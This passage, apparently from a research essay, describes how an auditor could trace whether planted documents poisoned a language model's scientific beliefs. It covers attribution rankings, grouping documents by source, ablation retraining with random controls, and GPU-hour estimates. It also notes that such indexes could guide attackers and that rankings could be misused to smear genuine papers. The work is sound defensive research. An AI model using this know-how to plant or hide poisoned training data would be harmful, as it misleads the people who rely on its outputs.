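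In an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, which Matlin and colleagues discuss, dropping the 10% of documents that contributed most to a small model's toxic language reduced the toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the corpus reduced it by 33% and noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing particular tokens worked much better. But a planted claim about an obscure protein should come from far fewer documents than toxic language, which occurs all over the web.

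An honest paper can also rank as high as a planted one. In the frequency model, the one genuine passage about the virus has the same effect on the odds as each of the 100 planted ones, because influence measures a text's effect, not its author's intentions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A company embarrassed by a genuine finding might use such a ranking to present the paper behind it as poison, so an auditor should name the method before running it.

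Later training makes a document's influence even harder to trace. Matlin and colleagues point out that the course of training contains information that the final checkpoint lacks. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why TrackStar did worse on the most common facts, which a model learns early and then barely adjusts. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so their work doesn't show how post-training changes the influence of a pretraining document.

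All these methods need the model's parameters as well as its corpus, so an outsider would usually have to use an open model as a stand-in. That is risky because gradient matches don't always carry over from one model to another, as Reddy and colleagues found. A developer running the audit internally would have to guard the index because, as Matlin and colleagues note, a map of which sources shape which abilities could also guide an attacker.

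### From a ranking to a test

These methods are more useful together, because a ranking can narrow the search and retraining can then check the result. No published audit of a scientific prior seems to have combined them, but the tools exist. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library that includes MAGIC and TrackStar and can handle pretraining corpora.

The auditor would begin by writing many paraphrases of both hypotheses, in different word orders. Grosse and colleagues found that a document had almost no influence unless the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the completion. If the auditor tested only "the fish died because of a virus", documents that mentioned the virus before the dead fish could drop out of the ranking.

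Next, the auditor would rank the corpus with a keyword search for documents that state the theory and with an attribution method for documents that influenced the model. If the developer had kept checkpoints, an attribution method that uses them would be better. The auditor would then group the documents by source, using the records described in the previous section, and look for groups whose members appear in the rankings much more often than expected for the group's size. A hundred passages with small individual scores can stand out as a group. Grouping also makes false alarms less harmful, since honest documents that rank high by accident should be scattered over many unrelated sources.

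The third step is to train two small models, one on the full corpus (or a sample that keeps all the documents about the question) and one on the same data without the suspect group. A third model should serve as a control, trained without the same number of randomly chosen documents on the question. In the lake example, removing 100 of the 200 passages at random would leave the virus theory's share at about half, while removing the planted ones would cut it to 1%. If the odds fell just as far in the control, the suspect group would not be responsible.

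The number of runs needed depends on how much the odds vary by chance from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 bit, which is a guess. Three runs with the suspect group and three without it would measure the difference with a standard error of 0.8 bits, which is small enough to detect a shift of 6.7 bits. Detecting the 0.9-bit shift suggested by the experiments of Graf and colleagues at three standard errors would take about 22 runs of each kind. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens takes roughly 300 hours on one H100, so all 44 runs would need about 13,000 GPU-hours. A large developer could easily do this for a few important hypotheses, but not for every hypothesis that a discovery system considers. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the suspect documents would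 take fewer GPU-hours.

If the odds fall by as much as they originally jumped, the auditor has found the source of the change. If they fall by less, other documents may account for the rest, or the small model may learn differently from the large one. The second possibility is serious because Grosse and colleagues found that influential documents for an 810-million-parameter model mostly shared a few words with the output, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme. A small model could therefore fail to show the effect of documents that support a theory indirectly, so failing to reproduce the jump would not rule them out as its cause.

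A successful test would show how many bits of the prior depend on that one group of documents. Anyone using the system could then subtract those bits and check whether the conclusion still holds. The test would not establish that anyone had planted the documents, because genuine papers can raise the odds too.
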